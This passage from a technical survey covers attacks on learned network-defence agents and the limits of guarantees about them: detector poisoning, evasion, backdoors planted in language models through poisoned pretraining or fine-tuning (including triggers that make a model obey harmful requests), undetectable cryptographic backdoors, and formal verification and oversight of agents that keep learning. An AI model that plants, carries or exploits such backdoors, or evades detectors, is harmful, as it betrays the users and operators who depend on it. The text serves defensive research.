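| Poisoning | During training, including any learning in use | Part of the data the agent learns from |
| Backdoor | Planted before use, active when the trigger appears | The training data, the training program or the weights, and later an input |

Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but a dishonest developer can also build one in directly.

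### Evasion and its limits

Much of the theory treats an input as a point in feature space, with one coordinate for each feature. Suppose a detector multiplies two features of a file by 3 and 4, adds the results and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. A malicious file's sum exceeds the threshold by 10. The smallest change that removes the excess lowers the first feature by 1.2 and the second by 1.6, because 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. With 10,000 features that each have a weight of 0.1, lowering every feature by 0.01 also lowers the sum by 10. This is one reason tiny changes to a picture can fool a neural network.

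An opponent can change each pixel of a picture freely, but a program or network connection must still work afterwards. If the malicious program needs the first feature in the example to stay the same, the opponent has to lower the second by 2.5 to evade the detector. If it needs both to stay the same, the opponent cannot evade this detector.

At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), the computer scientist Yevgeniy Vorobeychik distinguished attacks in feature space from realizable attacks, which change the actual file, keep its malicious effect and still escape detection. Realizable attacks are harder, but files often have room for material that does not affect what they do. Nadeem and colleagues cite a study in which altering less than 1% of a malicious program's code fooled several leading classifiers.

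Network traffic imposes similar limits. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes web requests by the short byte sequences they contain. A given set of features may not match any valid request, and finding the closest valid request is computationally hard. Approximations work, but they can make a request much longer, which attracts attention.

An intruder who evades the detector that produces an agent's alerts also evades the agent. An opponent can also set off false alarms at will, which might cause an agent like the one Nyberg and colleagues trained without noise to disrupt the network on its own.

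### When the opponent supplies part of the experience

An opponent can poison a frozen agent only before its developers release it, but an agent that keeps learning can be poisoned for as long as it is in use, because some of its experience comes from the opponent. The opponent only has to send new traffic and does not need permission to edit stored data. At the National Academies workshop, Wenke Lee described an early experiment in which his team sent fake traffic alongside the real attack and misled a system that learned to detect worms (programs that spread by themselves).

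Some detectors learn what is normal, raise an alarm at anything unusual and relearn as the network changes. In the simplest version, "normal" is a running mean c. The detector accepts an observation x if it lies within 1 unit of c, and then moves the mean 1% of the way towards it:

c′ = c + 0.01 · (x − c)

If every observation lies exactly 1 unit ahead of the current mean, each one moves the mean by 0.01 units, so 100 observations move it by 1 unit. The detector never raises an alarm, because every observation is within the limit when it arrives. After 150 observations, the detector accepts an attack that was originally 2.5 units from the mean.

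Kloft and Laskov proved that if each observation contributes 1/n to this kind of detector's mean, then i observations can shift the mean by at most i/n units. In the example, n is 100. They assumed that the opponent knows the method and the current mean, since a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

The shift is much slower if the detector gives equal weight to everything it has ever accepted, because each new observation then counts for less than the one before. Starting from n observations, the shift after i more is at most:

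ln(1 + i/n)

With n = 100, the opponent needs at least 172 observations to move the mean by 1 unit and about 1,900 to move it by 3. But the detector also adapts more slowly to genuine changes. Once it has stored 10,000 observations, 100 new ones make up only 1% of its mean.

### What limits the shift

So far the opponent has supplied all the new data. On a real network, ordinary traffic arrives as well and pulls the mean back. Let ν be the opponent's share of the observations and D the distance the mean has moved. Each of the opponent's observations pushes it forward by 1/n, and each ordinary one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when:

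ν = (1 − ν) · D, which gives D = ν/(1 − ν)

The average shift never exceeds this value, however long the opponent continues. The limit is about 0.05 units for an opponent with 5% of the traffic, 0.25 units with 20%, and 1 unit with half. The result assumes that ordinary traffic does not change and that the detector accepts all of it.

The second assumption can fail because a detector that has shifted may reject some ordinary traffic, and the remaining ordinary traffic pulls it back less strongly. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on false alarms. If the detector exceeds it, the operator restores a safe earlier version and temporarily switches learning off. With 5% of the traffic under hostile control and a false alarm limit of 0.5%, the bound on the average shift rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 units. However, an opponent who cannot corrupt the detector could still provoke false alarms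 to keep it from learning.

Tests of the theory used recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 units outside the accepted region, so a small shift in that region could let them in. According to the formula, an opponent would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of one attack that required 15.2%, the opponent failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

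An attacker would find these shares hard to reach on a busy public website. On a quiet internal server, a single compromised computer might produce a larger share. The proofs also apply only to a mean. One example can affect a deep neural network's response to many different inputs, and that effect is much harder to bound.

### Fast learning and resistance to manipulation

The running mean responds to a patient opponent as it does to a genuine change in the office's habits, so the setting that makes it adapt faster also makes it easier for the opponent to move. The table compares three settings. The middle column assumes a sudden genuine change small enough for the detector to accept, and the last column assumes that the opponent supplies all the data.

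| Weight of each new observation | Observations needed to cover 90% of a genuine change | Observations an opponent needs to shift the mean by 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 10 |
| 1% | 230 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 1,000 |

Making the detector ten times harder to move also makes it about ten times slower to adapt. If the acceptance limit is tight, a genuine change in traffic may exceed it, and the detector will then reject the new traffic and never adapt to it.

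Limiting the opponent's share of the data is more effective. The bound ν/(1 − ν) does not depend on how much each observation counts, so a detector can learn fairly quickly and still have a small limit on its average shift. But someone has to keep the opponent's share small, which is difficult without knowing who produced the data.

This tradeoff would be most severe for Kott and Stump's battlefield agents, because they would have few examples to learn from and each one would have to strongly influence what they learn.

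### Poisoned text and language models

Some defenders use language models, whose developers collect much of the training text from the public web. Earlier research assumed that an opponent had to control a certain percentage of this text, which would be impractical for large models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage.

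Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

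This seems to contradict the result for the running mean, where the opponent's share of the data limits how far the attack can go. The results probably differ because ordinary observations pull the mean back toward its normal value, while ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger and so does little to weaken the model's response to it. Further training on clean text did weaken a similar backdoor, but slowly.

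The experiments do not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished assistant or a network defender. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, so the number of documents needed could differ for larger models.

Later work gives mixed evidence on whether backdoors survive further training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted during initial training survived clean later training in agents with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. After initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor. But the poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share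 in Souly and colleagues' largest model, so this did not test the 250-document figure. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

An organisation that buys a trained agent also has to trust the company that trained it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) study a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change an input to get the answer they want. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing.

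Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and nobody can detect it by submitting inputs and examining the answers. The backdoor responds only to inputs with a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the key. Someone who reads the network's code might still notice the part that checks signatures.

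The second theorem covers an inspector who can see the training data and every weight. The trainer uses the agreed method and data and manipulates only the random numbers the method needs, yet no efficient inspector can detect the backdoor. This result assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

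The proof of the second theorem covers a simple network with one hidden layer, where the hidden weights are random and fixed and training sets only the output weights. Defenders such as KEEP also learn their hidden-layer weights. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, but this is broader than what they prove for an inspector with full access. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to extend undetectability to modern neural networks.

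An opponent who can only poison data has less power than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. If the opponent's examples are enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can rerun the training and learn it too. Experiments on four language models agreed with the theorem. But the defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of triggers, which may be very hard to find, and reconstructing the rule does not by itself remove the backdoor.

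### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Further training may not remove a backdoor. The 2022 paper proves that a dishonest trainer can rewrite any network so that standard training leaves it unchanged. Adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the answers helps only if the noise is large compared with the change that activates the backdoor, and too much noise also spoils the answers to honest inputs.

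Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that an attacker can also corrupt the answers to every input near the chosen one, so averaging over those inputs fails. They propose a different method, which removes the corruption without having to detect it first.

Suppose the correct answer is three times the input, and an attacker has corrupted a model so that it answers most inputs correctly but gives a false answer for 10. The user picks a random number u from a very large range, asks for the answers to 10 + u and u, and subtracts the second from the first. If u is 7, a correct model gives 51 and 21, and the difference is 30, the right answer for 10. Each question looks random on its own, so the attacker cannot make many of the answers wrong without ruining the model's general accuracy. If the model is wrong on 5% of random inputs, one attempt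 fails at most 10% of the time, and the majority answer from five independent attempts is wrong less than 1% of the time.

This works because the correct answers follow a simple rule that connects different inputs. The 2024 paper proves results for cases where the true answers are close to linear or polynomial functions, or to a class that includes shallow decision trees. The assumption is about the world, so an attacker cannot break it by altering the model. The principle is promising, but developers cannot yet apply it to a network defender because nobody has shown that the best response to an intrusion follows such a rule, and each decision requires several queries.

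### Defences and their costs

Developers can record the provenance of training data, meaning where each example came from and who handled it. They can then limit how much any one source contributes and remove its examples if it later proves hostile. Tracking provenance takes storage and careful administration. It also fails if an intruder controls a legitimate sensor, because the data will be correctly recorded as coming from a trusted source. Rejecting data from unknown sources would deprive a battlefield agent of most of what it needs to learn.

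When several agents share what they learn, robust averaging, such as taking the median, can limit the influence of a compromised one. Suppose five agents propose changing a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 20. The ordinary average is 4.8, but the median is 1.0. However, the agent proposing 20 may be honest and the only one to have encountered a new attack, in which case the median discards what it learned.

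For larger collections, the order of averaging and taking medians matters. Suppose every batch of three values contains two honest values of 1 and a false value of 100. Averaging each batch and then taking the median of the averages gives 34. Taking the median of each batch and then averaging the medians gives 1. Goldwasser and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that taking medians first is robust even if most batches contain false values, and reasonably accurate when honest values are spread symmetrically. It would not help if false values were the majority within most batches.

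Delayed learning gives operators time to check new data before an agent learns from it. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing the data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. If the normal rate is 0.1% and the limit is 0.5%, operators would expect 0.5 false alarms in 500 harmless requests at the normal rate and 2.5 at the limit, counts that are hard to tell apart. In 10,000 requests, they would expect 10 and 50, which are easier to tell apart. However, the agent then stays a day behind both genuine changes and new attacks.

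Operators can also test every update on trusted reference data that the opponent could not have influenced. Experts have to collect and check this data, and it goes out of date. After the network changes, an uncorrupted update may do worse on old reference data than the agent it should replace. The test also misses backdoors whose triggers are absent from the reference data, just as ordinary benchmarks missed the backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

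### A reason for states to break in early

In *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffman (2021) argues that these weaknesses could make conflict between states more dangerous. To deceive a learned defence reliably, an attacker needs to know a specific flaw in it. If the system is not public, the attacker may have to enter the other state's network to find or create one long before any attack, perhaps while developers are still training the system.

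Defenders also have an incentive to break into an opponent's network. Strengthening a system against one kind of deception can leave it open to another, so a state may want to find out exactly which methods its opponent has, and the best source is the opponent's own network. The victim cannot easily tell whether the intrusion is for defence or to prepare an attack, and may respond as if an attack were imminent.

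Hoffman calls the forecast speculative and presents it as a possible worst case. It assumes that learned systems will become capable of sophisticated, large-scale automated defence and that the weaknesses known in 2021 will persist. The repeated failures to repair KataGo support the second assumption, but the first has not come true yet, at least for defenders that learn their responses by reinforcement learning. States already break into one another's networks for many other reasons, so the additional effect would be hard to measure. Continual learning could strengthen that effect, because a stolen copy of a defender's weights would soon be out of date, giving the intruder a reason to stay in the network or return.

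## What can be proved or tested about a learned agent

A proof, unlike a test, covers every input in a stated range, including any backdoor triggers there that no tester has thought of. Verification is the search for such a proof. It requires a neural network with fixed weights, a range of inputs, and a specification, which states precisely what the network must or must not do. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the network meets the specification for every input in the range. It may instead find an input that breaks the specification (a counterexample), or run out of time.

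### A small proof

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each have any value between 0 and 1. Its output is:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. Trying inputs one by one cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many.

The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the lowest and highest value of each part in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first term lies between 0 and 1. The second term has the same limits, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it allows both terms to be 1 at once, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

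Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1. Either way, y is at most 1, so the specification holds.

Better verifiers can prove this example without splitting, because they bound each ReLU with a straight line instead of a fixed number. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both terms gives:

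y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out because the lines preserve the fact that one difference falls as the other rises.

If further training doubles the weight of the first term, the network computes y = 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, y is 2, which breaks the specification. The old proof was correct, but it does not apply to the new network.

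### Why some proofs take too long

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, an early verifier for networks with ReLUs, and proved that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but every known method for finding one can take exponentially longer as the problem grows.

The ReLUs make the network hard to verify. Each one is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to analyse. But 48 ReLUs have up to 2⁴⁸ combinations of states, about 281 trillion, and each additional ReLU doubles that maximum.

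The proof of NP-completeness turns logic puzzles into neural networks. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "a or b or not c". A network can compute it as:

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

This is 0 only if c is true and both a and b are false, the one combination that breaks the condition. Other units can force every input to be exactly 0 or 1. For a puzzle with 200 conditions, the network adds 200 such terms, and the total can reach 200 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

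A dishonest developer can also deliberately create cases that are hard to verify. If a verifier could always determine quickly whether small input changes alter a classifier's answer, it could distinguish a classifier containing one of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors from an honest classifier that resists such changes.

Most networks do not encode logic puzzles, and the leading verifiers handle many of them by combining bound propagation with branching. They first compute bounds layer by layer, as in the small example. If the bounds are too loose, they split the problem, either by dividing an input's range or by treating a ReLU's on and off cases separately, and compute tighter bounds for each part. They discard the parts they have proved and split the rest again. They stop when no parts remain, when they find a counterexample, or when time runs out.

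### What verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest annual comparison of verifiers. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The table shows some of them.

| Task | Weights in the network | Property to prove | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
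| Controlling a simulated drone | 275 | The drone's motion is stable within a given region | 80 |
| Filtering sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | All points in a region around similar sentences get the same label | 1,080 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice follows ten rules about the aircraft's positions and movements | 186 |
| Recognising objects with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes very slightly | 200 |
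| Running databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Errors stay within limits, or a larger input gives a larger output | 194 |
| Recognising objects with VGG-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same if between one and all 150,528 pixel values change | 18 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation and branching, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes bounds without branching, claimed only 544 proofs. It ran without a graphics processor, which explains some of the gap, but the lack of branching probably explains much of the rest.

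Verification has improved a lot since Reluplex. The aircraft problems originally took between seconds and days to verify, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

The 94% success rate can't be assumed for an arbitrary network, because the organisers and participants chose problems of manageable size, and the developers of the vision transformers made them shallow and narrow enough for verifiers to handle. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty, since checking a network against changes to one pixel of a picture is a much smaller problem than checking it against changes to every pixel. In a separate test, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the problems for one network.

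A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, and Agate, which had a bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples, had 955. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers had produced it in two months with an AI coding tool. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit can depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers want each verifier to eventually output a proof that an independent program can check. Operators would then not have to trust the verifier's own code.

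### Controllers in computer networks

Researchers have verified several learned controllers that manage traffic and computing resources. Like network defenders, these controllers act repeatedly, and each action affects what they observe next, but they do not face an intruder.

Eliyahu and colleagues built a verifier called whiRL for such controllers. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) describe its results and present a second version in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers used both versions to examine Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data, Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video, and DeepRM, which assigns jobs to processors and memory.

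The original whiRL searched for a violation within k steps of a starting state by analysing k linked copies of the neural network. This can reveal a failure within those steps but cannot rule out a later one. The second version adds k-induction. Suppose the specification is that Aurora must eventually raise its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent. To violate it, Aurora would have to run forever without raising the rate, and so go k steps in a row without an increase. If the verifier proves that no such sequence can occur from any state, the specification holds for runs of any length.

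| Controller | Specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Never lower the rate in excellent conditions | The original whiRL found a counterexample; the new version set a limit on the size of the wrong decrease |
| Aurora | Eventually raise the rate if conditions stay excellent | Proved with k = 2 in a few seconds |
| Aurora | Eventually lower the rate if conditions stay poor | Proved with k = 5 in about 4.5 hours |
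| Pensieve | Raise the resolution before the video ends in excellent conditions | The original whiRL found a counterexample |
| Pensieve | Lower the resolution before the video ends in poor conditions | Proved with k = 1 in about 20 minutes, for a limited range of download times |
| DeepRM | Wait if no resources are free | Always false when all the waiting jobs are identical |

Aurora is tiny, with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 48 units, yet one proof took hours because it covered five linked copies.

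The DeepRM result is the most useful for an operator. The original whiRL had found individual cases in which DeepRM tried to start a job when no processor or memory was free. Amir and colleagues proved that whenever the queue contained identical jobs, DeepRM preferred starting the second job to waiting, regardless of the available resources, so the earlier cases were instances of a general flaw in the policy.

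The Aurora proofs also show why an operator should read the formula as well as its description. Amir and colleagues describe poor conditions as high latency and heavy packet loss. But in the formula they verified, latency stays close to its minimum, and data leaves the sender at least twice as fast as it arrives. These conditions describe a network that drops excess packets immediately, so the proof does not show that Aurora slows down when packets pile up in long queues.

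Newer work covers wider ranges of inputs. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, note that earlier studies mostly checked a controller near particular inputs chosen by experts. Their tool, diffRL, compares two copies of the same controller on related inputs. One specification is that a small change must not alter the action too much:

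|π(x + s) − π(x)| ≤ d, for every input x in the range and every permitted change s

Here π(x) is the action for input x, expressed as a number. Pensieve chooses among six resolutions. If the specification lets a small input change s move that choice by at most two levels, 12 pairs of choices are forbidden, such as the highest resolution for x and the lowest for x + s. diffRL sends each pair to a verifier as a separate problem with a ten-minute limit. If the verifier proves all 12 pairs impossible, the specification holds.

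Zangooei and colleagues applied diffRL to Pensieve, Aurora and CMARS, which allocates wireless capacity, and found counterexamples that mattered in practice and were not obvious beforehand. They point out that a controller can pass such checks and still be useless. For example, one that always takes the same action would satisfy the specification above.

The method would be harder to use on a network defender. MiniCAGE has 145 actions, so a rule that small changes must never alter the action would create 145 × 144 = 20,880 forbidden pairs. If each pair takes up to ten minutes to check, one machine might need 145 days to check them all.

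diffRL also assumes that a controller with a fixed set of actions always takes the most probable one. KEEP does much worse under that rule than when it draws its actions at random, so a proof about its most probable action would not apply to the defender in use.

For a defender that chooses its actions at random, the specification has to limit their probabilities. Suppose a verifier proves that a forbidden action's score is always at least 7 below the highest score. Under softmax, the action's probability is then below e⁻⁷, or about 0.09%. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day could still take the action almost once a day on average, so removing the action from its options would be safer.

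*Canopy* (2024) uses desired properties to guide the training of a congestion controller, with the aim of improving it. *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (2026) proposes extending the proof from the controller to the control loop by combining guarantees for the loop's parts.

### Rules that nobody can write down

The instruction "do not cut off the critical server" is fairly easy to turn into a specification because the agent's output names both the action and the target. The specification could require that, for every observation, isolating that server scores lower than some other action. An observation in CAGE 2 is a list of 52 ones and zeros, so there are about 4.5 quadrillion possible observations. That is too many to test one by one, but a verifier can treat them as a single range.

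Even this specification has gaps. The agent could also cut off the server by blocking the only connection to it, or by shutting down another machine that everyone needs in order to log in. Someone has to list these actions and revise the list whenever the network changes.

The rule "Treat only hostile activity as hostile" is much harder, because no input records whether activity is hostile. Suppose a technician and an intruder use the same remote-control program and produce the same list of 52 ones and zeros. An agent that sees only this list must respond to both the same way, so no policy can satisfy the rule, however good the verifier is. Extra sensors could distinguish some cases, but an intruder can imitate whatever legitimate users do.

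Developers could instead require the agent to agree with a set of labelled examples, but this would test the agent only on those examples, not on new activity. Labelled examples are also hard to obtain for actions. Zangooei and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning nobody knows the best action in each state before training.

Amir and colleagues chose network controllers partly because people had designed the controllers' inputs. A measurement such as latency has an agreed meaning, so an expert can write a rule about it. If an agent learns its own representation from raw bytes, an expert can still write rules about particular bytes, but can write one about "traffic that looks like a backup" only if a known number in the neural network represents that idea. Even if researchers found such a number, further training could change what it represents.

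The chatbot problems in the verification competition illustrate one way around this, and its limits. A chatbot might have to recognise when someone asks whether it is human. The benchmark's developers took such questions, created variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers. They treated each list as a point and drew the smallest box that contained all the points. The specification requires a small neural network to give every point in the box the right label.

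A proof of this kind covers infinitely many points, but the box only approximates the question's meaning. It may include points that match no sentence and exclude a new way of asking the question. Proofs about an agent's learned representation of "backup traffic" would have the same weakness, and an intruder would look for malicious traffic that falls inside the box.

### What tests can show

Operators have to rely on tests where no proof is available. For critical systems, Kott and colleagues considered formal proofs of what an agent can do, extensive tests that give only informal guarantees, and several agents that vote on each action.

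If an agent fails in a share p of cases, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.1%, 3,000 trials would pass without a failure about 5% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So if 3,000 trials produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For n trials without a failure, this upper limit is about 3/n.

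| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this still allows at 1,000 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |
| 1.1 million | 0.00027% | 1 a year |

One failure a day might be acceptable if the agent merely restarts a laptop unnecessarily, but not if it erases a server.

The trials also have to be independent. Six CAGE 4 games of 500 steps contain 3,000 decisions, but decisions in the same game depend on the same network and attack. If a failure can affect a whole game, testers need 3,000 games to support the 0.1% failure limit for games. They also have to recognise failures, which is difficult on a real network.

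A more basic problem is that the calculation applies only if the cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases, and an intelligent opponent can change that distribution. Suppose one situation in a million makes the agent ignore an intruder. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen situations would miss it 99.7% of the time. An attacker who discovers the situation can recreate it in every attack, so the failure rate during attacks could approach 100%. Testers can use trained attackers to search for such situations directly, but they can miss some.

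Voting helps when agents make mistakes independently. If three such agents are each wrong 1% of the time, at least two are wrong at once only about 0.03% of the time. However, agents trained in the same simulator probably share weaknesses, as the Go programs did despite their different architectures, and voting gives no protection if an opponent finds a case in which all three are wrong.

### When the agent changes

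The most direct way to keep a guarantee is to verify every new version before using it. The old version can keep running during verification. This is practical for small networks and simple specifications, since many problems in the 2026 competition had time limits of a few minutes or less. But it limits how fast the agent can learn. If a proof took 4.5 hours and the controller changed every hour, each version would be out of date before its proof was finished.

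Retraining can also change whether an agent can be proved to meet its specification. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards. Some copies reacted to the ratio between the highest and lowest values in their recent measurements, while others reacted to the values themselves. They would therefore behave differently on networks unlike those in training, and this difference could not be seen from their rewards. An operator cannot assume that a retrained agent that earns a similar reward still meets the specification.

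Incremental verification reuses parts of the old proof. In the small example, the proof had two cases. Doubling the weight of the first term affects only the case in which x₁ is larger than x₂, so a verifier could recheck only that case and keep the other. IVAN, a method from 2023, starts from the cases that the verifier needed for the old network. On average it was roughly two to four times as fast as starting from scratch, but it was tested on small updates, such as rounding the weights. After extensive retraining, the old cases may no longer be useful.

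Dividing the network into parts can also save work. A verifier first proves that the output of an early part stays within certain limits, and then that the later part meets the specification for every input within those limits. If an update changes only the early part, the verifier only has to check that its output still stays within the limits. The developers of NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, published a method for verifying networks in parts in 2026, although its main purpose is to handle larger networks. For an agent with a frozen encoder and a small trainable module, this could avoid most of the repeated work.

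A verifier can also compare the new version with the old one. Zangooei and colleagues' formula works for two different policies as well as for two copies of the same policy. The specification format that the competition introduced in 2026 also allows several networks in one problem. In the small example, the old output is at most 1 and the limit is 1.5. If a verifier proves that an update never changes the output by more than 0.3, the new output is at most 1.3, so the specification still holds. This method works only if the old version satisfied the specification by a margin at least as large as the proven bound on the change.

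It is also possible to prove in advance that a whole range of updates is safe. Let the two terms in the small example have adjustable weights:

y = w₁ · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + w₂ · ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At most one term is above zero at a time, and neither ReLU exceeds 1, so y is at most 1.5 as long as both weights are at most 1.5. The agent can adjust the weights any number of times within this limit without a new proof, but doubling the first weight to 2 would exceed it. The latest version of NNV, another verifier in the 2026 competition, can analyse changes to weights as well as to inputs.

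Small permitted changes to the weights can add up in a large network. If a unit sums 1,000 inputs of 1 and each weight may move by up to 0.01, the sum may move by up to 10. The permitted range therefore has to be very narrow, or most weights have to stay fixed. Such a proof also applies only to a particular architecture. If an agent adds units by copying existing ones, as in Net2Net, the old proof about the output remains valid only until the copies begin to change.

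A proof about the update rule goes further, because it covers every version of the agent that the rule can produce. Suppose the agent can learn by any method, but after each update a program reduces any weight above 1.5 to 1.5. The small network will then always meet its specification, even if an opponent has poisoned the training data. Kloft and Laskov gave a proof of the same kind for a very simple learner, limiting how far an opponent can shift a detector's mean. PPO's clipping does not provide such a guarantee, because it is not tied to a safety specification.

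An update rule can also include a statistical test, so that a new version replaces the old one only if it passes, but the risk of error accumulates over repeated tests. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To keep the total risk below 5%, developers could allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first update and halve it for each later one. For a failure limit of 0.1%, the first update would then need about 3,700 trials without a failure, and each later update about 700 more than the one before, so the tenth would need about 9,900. Each test also needs new cases, since an agent might otherwise learn to pass the old ones.

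*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) does part of the proof while the system is running. A certificate is a second function that gives every state a number, for example positive for safe states and negative for dangerous ones. If no action the controller takes can turn a positive number into a negative one, a system that starts safe stays safe. Checking this near the current state is much easier than checking it everywhere, and the check can use the agent's latest version. But it requires a model of what can happen next. Engineers can often derive one from physics for a drone, while any model of a computer network may omit a vulnerability that an intruder uses.

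The specification can also go out of date. Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, argue that the goals and specifications of robots that learn in the physical world may change. The same applies to a defended network. If a company moves its payroll system to a new server, a proof that the agent never isolates the old server remains valid but no longer protects the payroll system.

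## How people limit and supervise an agent that keeps changing

Kott and Stump want a human controller to be able to observe, direct and modify everything their battlefield agent does, but they accept that intermittent communications will often make this impossible. Even with a working radio link, they think people's attention may run out before bandwidth does, since a large city might hold millions of connected devices per square kilometre. An operator who cannot follow the agent's actions as they happen has to set limits beforehand, and those limits have to hold for later versions of the agent as well as the version its developers tested.

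### A decision scheme with a human in the middle

The Prague workshop report by Kott and colleagues contains a scheme, written by Benjamin Blakely and Paul Théron, for deciding when an agent should ask for help. It has six stages:

1. Offline learning: before the agent goes into use, developers condense past data into a small set of patterns that fits on a small device.
2. Pattern recognition: the agent checks whether its observations clearly match one of these patterns.
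3. Online learning: if nothing matches, and time, power and safety margins allow, the agent uses a model that learns from its own past actions and their results.
4. Human operator: the agent offers an operator several options, or reports that it has found no acceptable one.
5. Game-theoretic search: the agent looks a few moves ahead for an action that will probably serve the mission.
6. Fail-safe: the agent does what its developers loaded in advance, such as taking no action, accepting a less certain action or shutting itself down.

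A separate component, the arbiter, reviews every proposed action. If the arbiter rejects an action, or a stage proposes none, the agent moves on to the next stage.

Suppose the agent finds an unfamiliar program on a vehicle's computer that matches no stored pattern. The online model proposes deleting the program, but the arbiter blocks this because the program might control the engine. The agent should then ask an operator. If the link is down or there is too little time, the agent searches for an answer itself.

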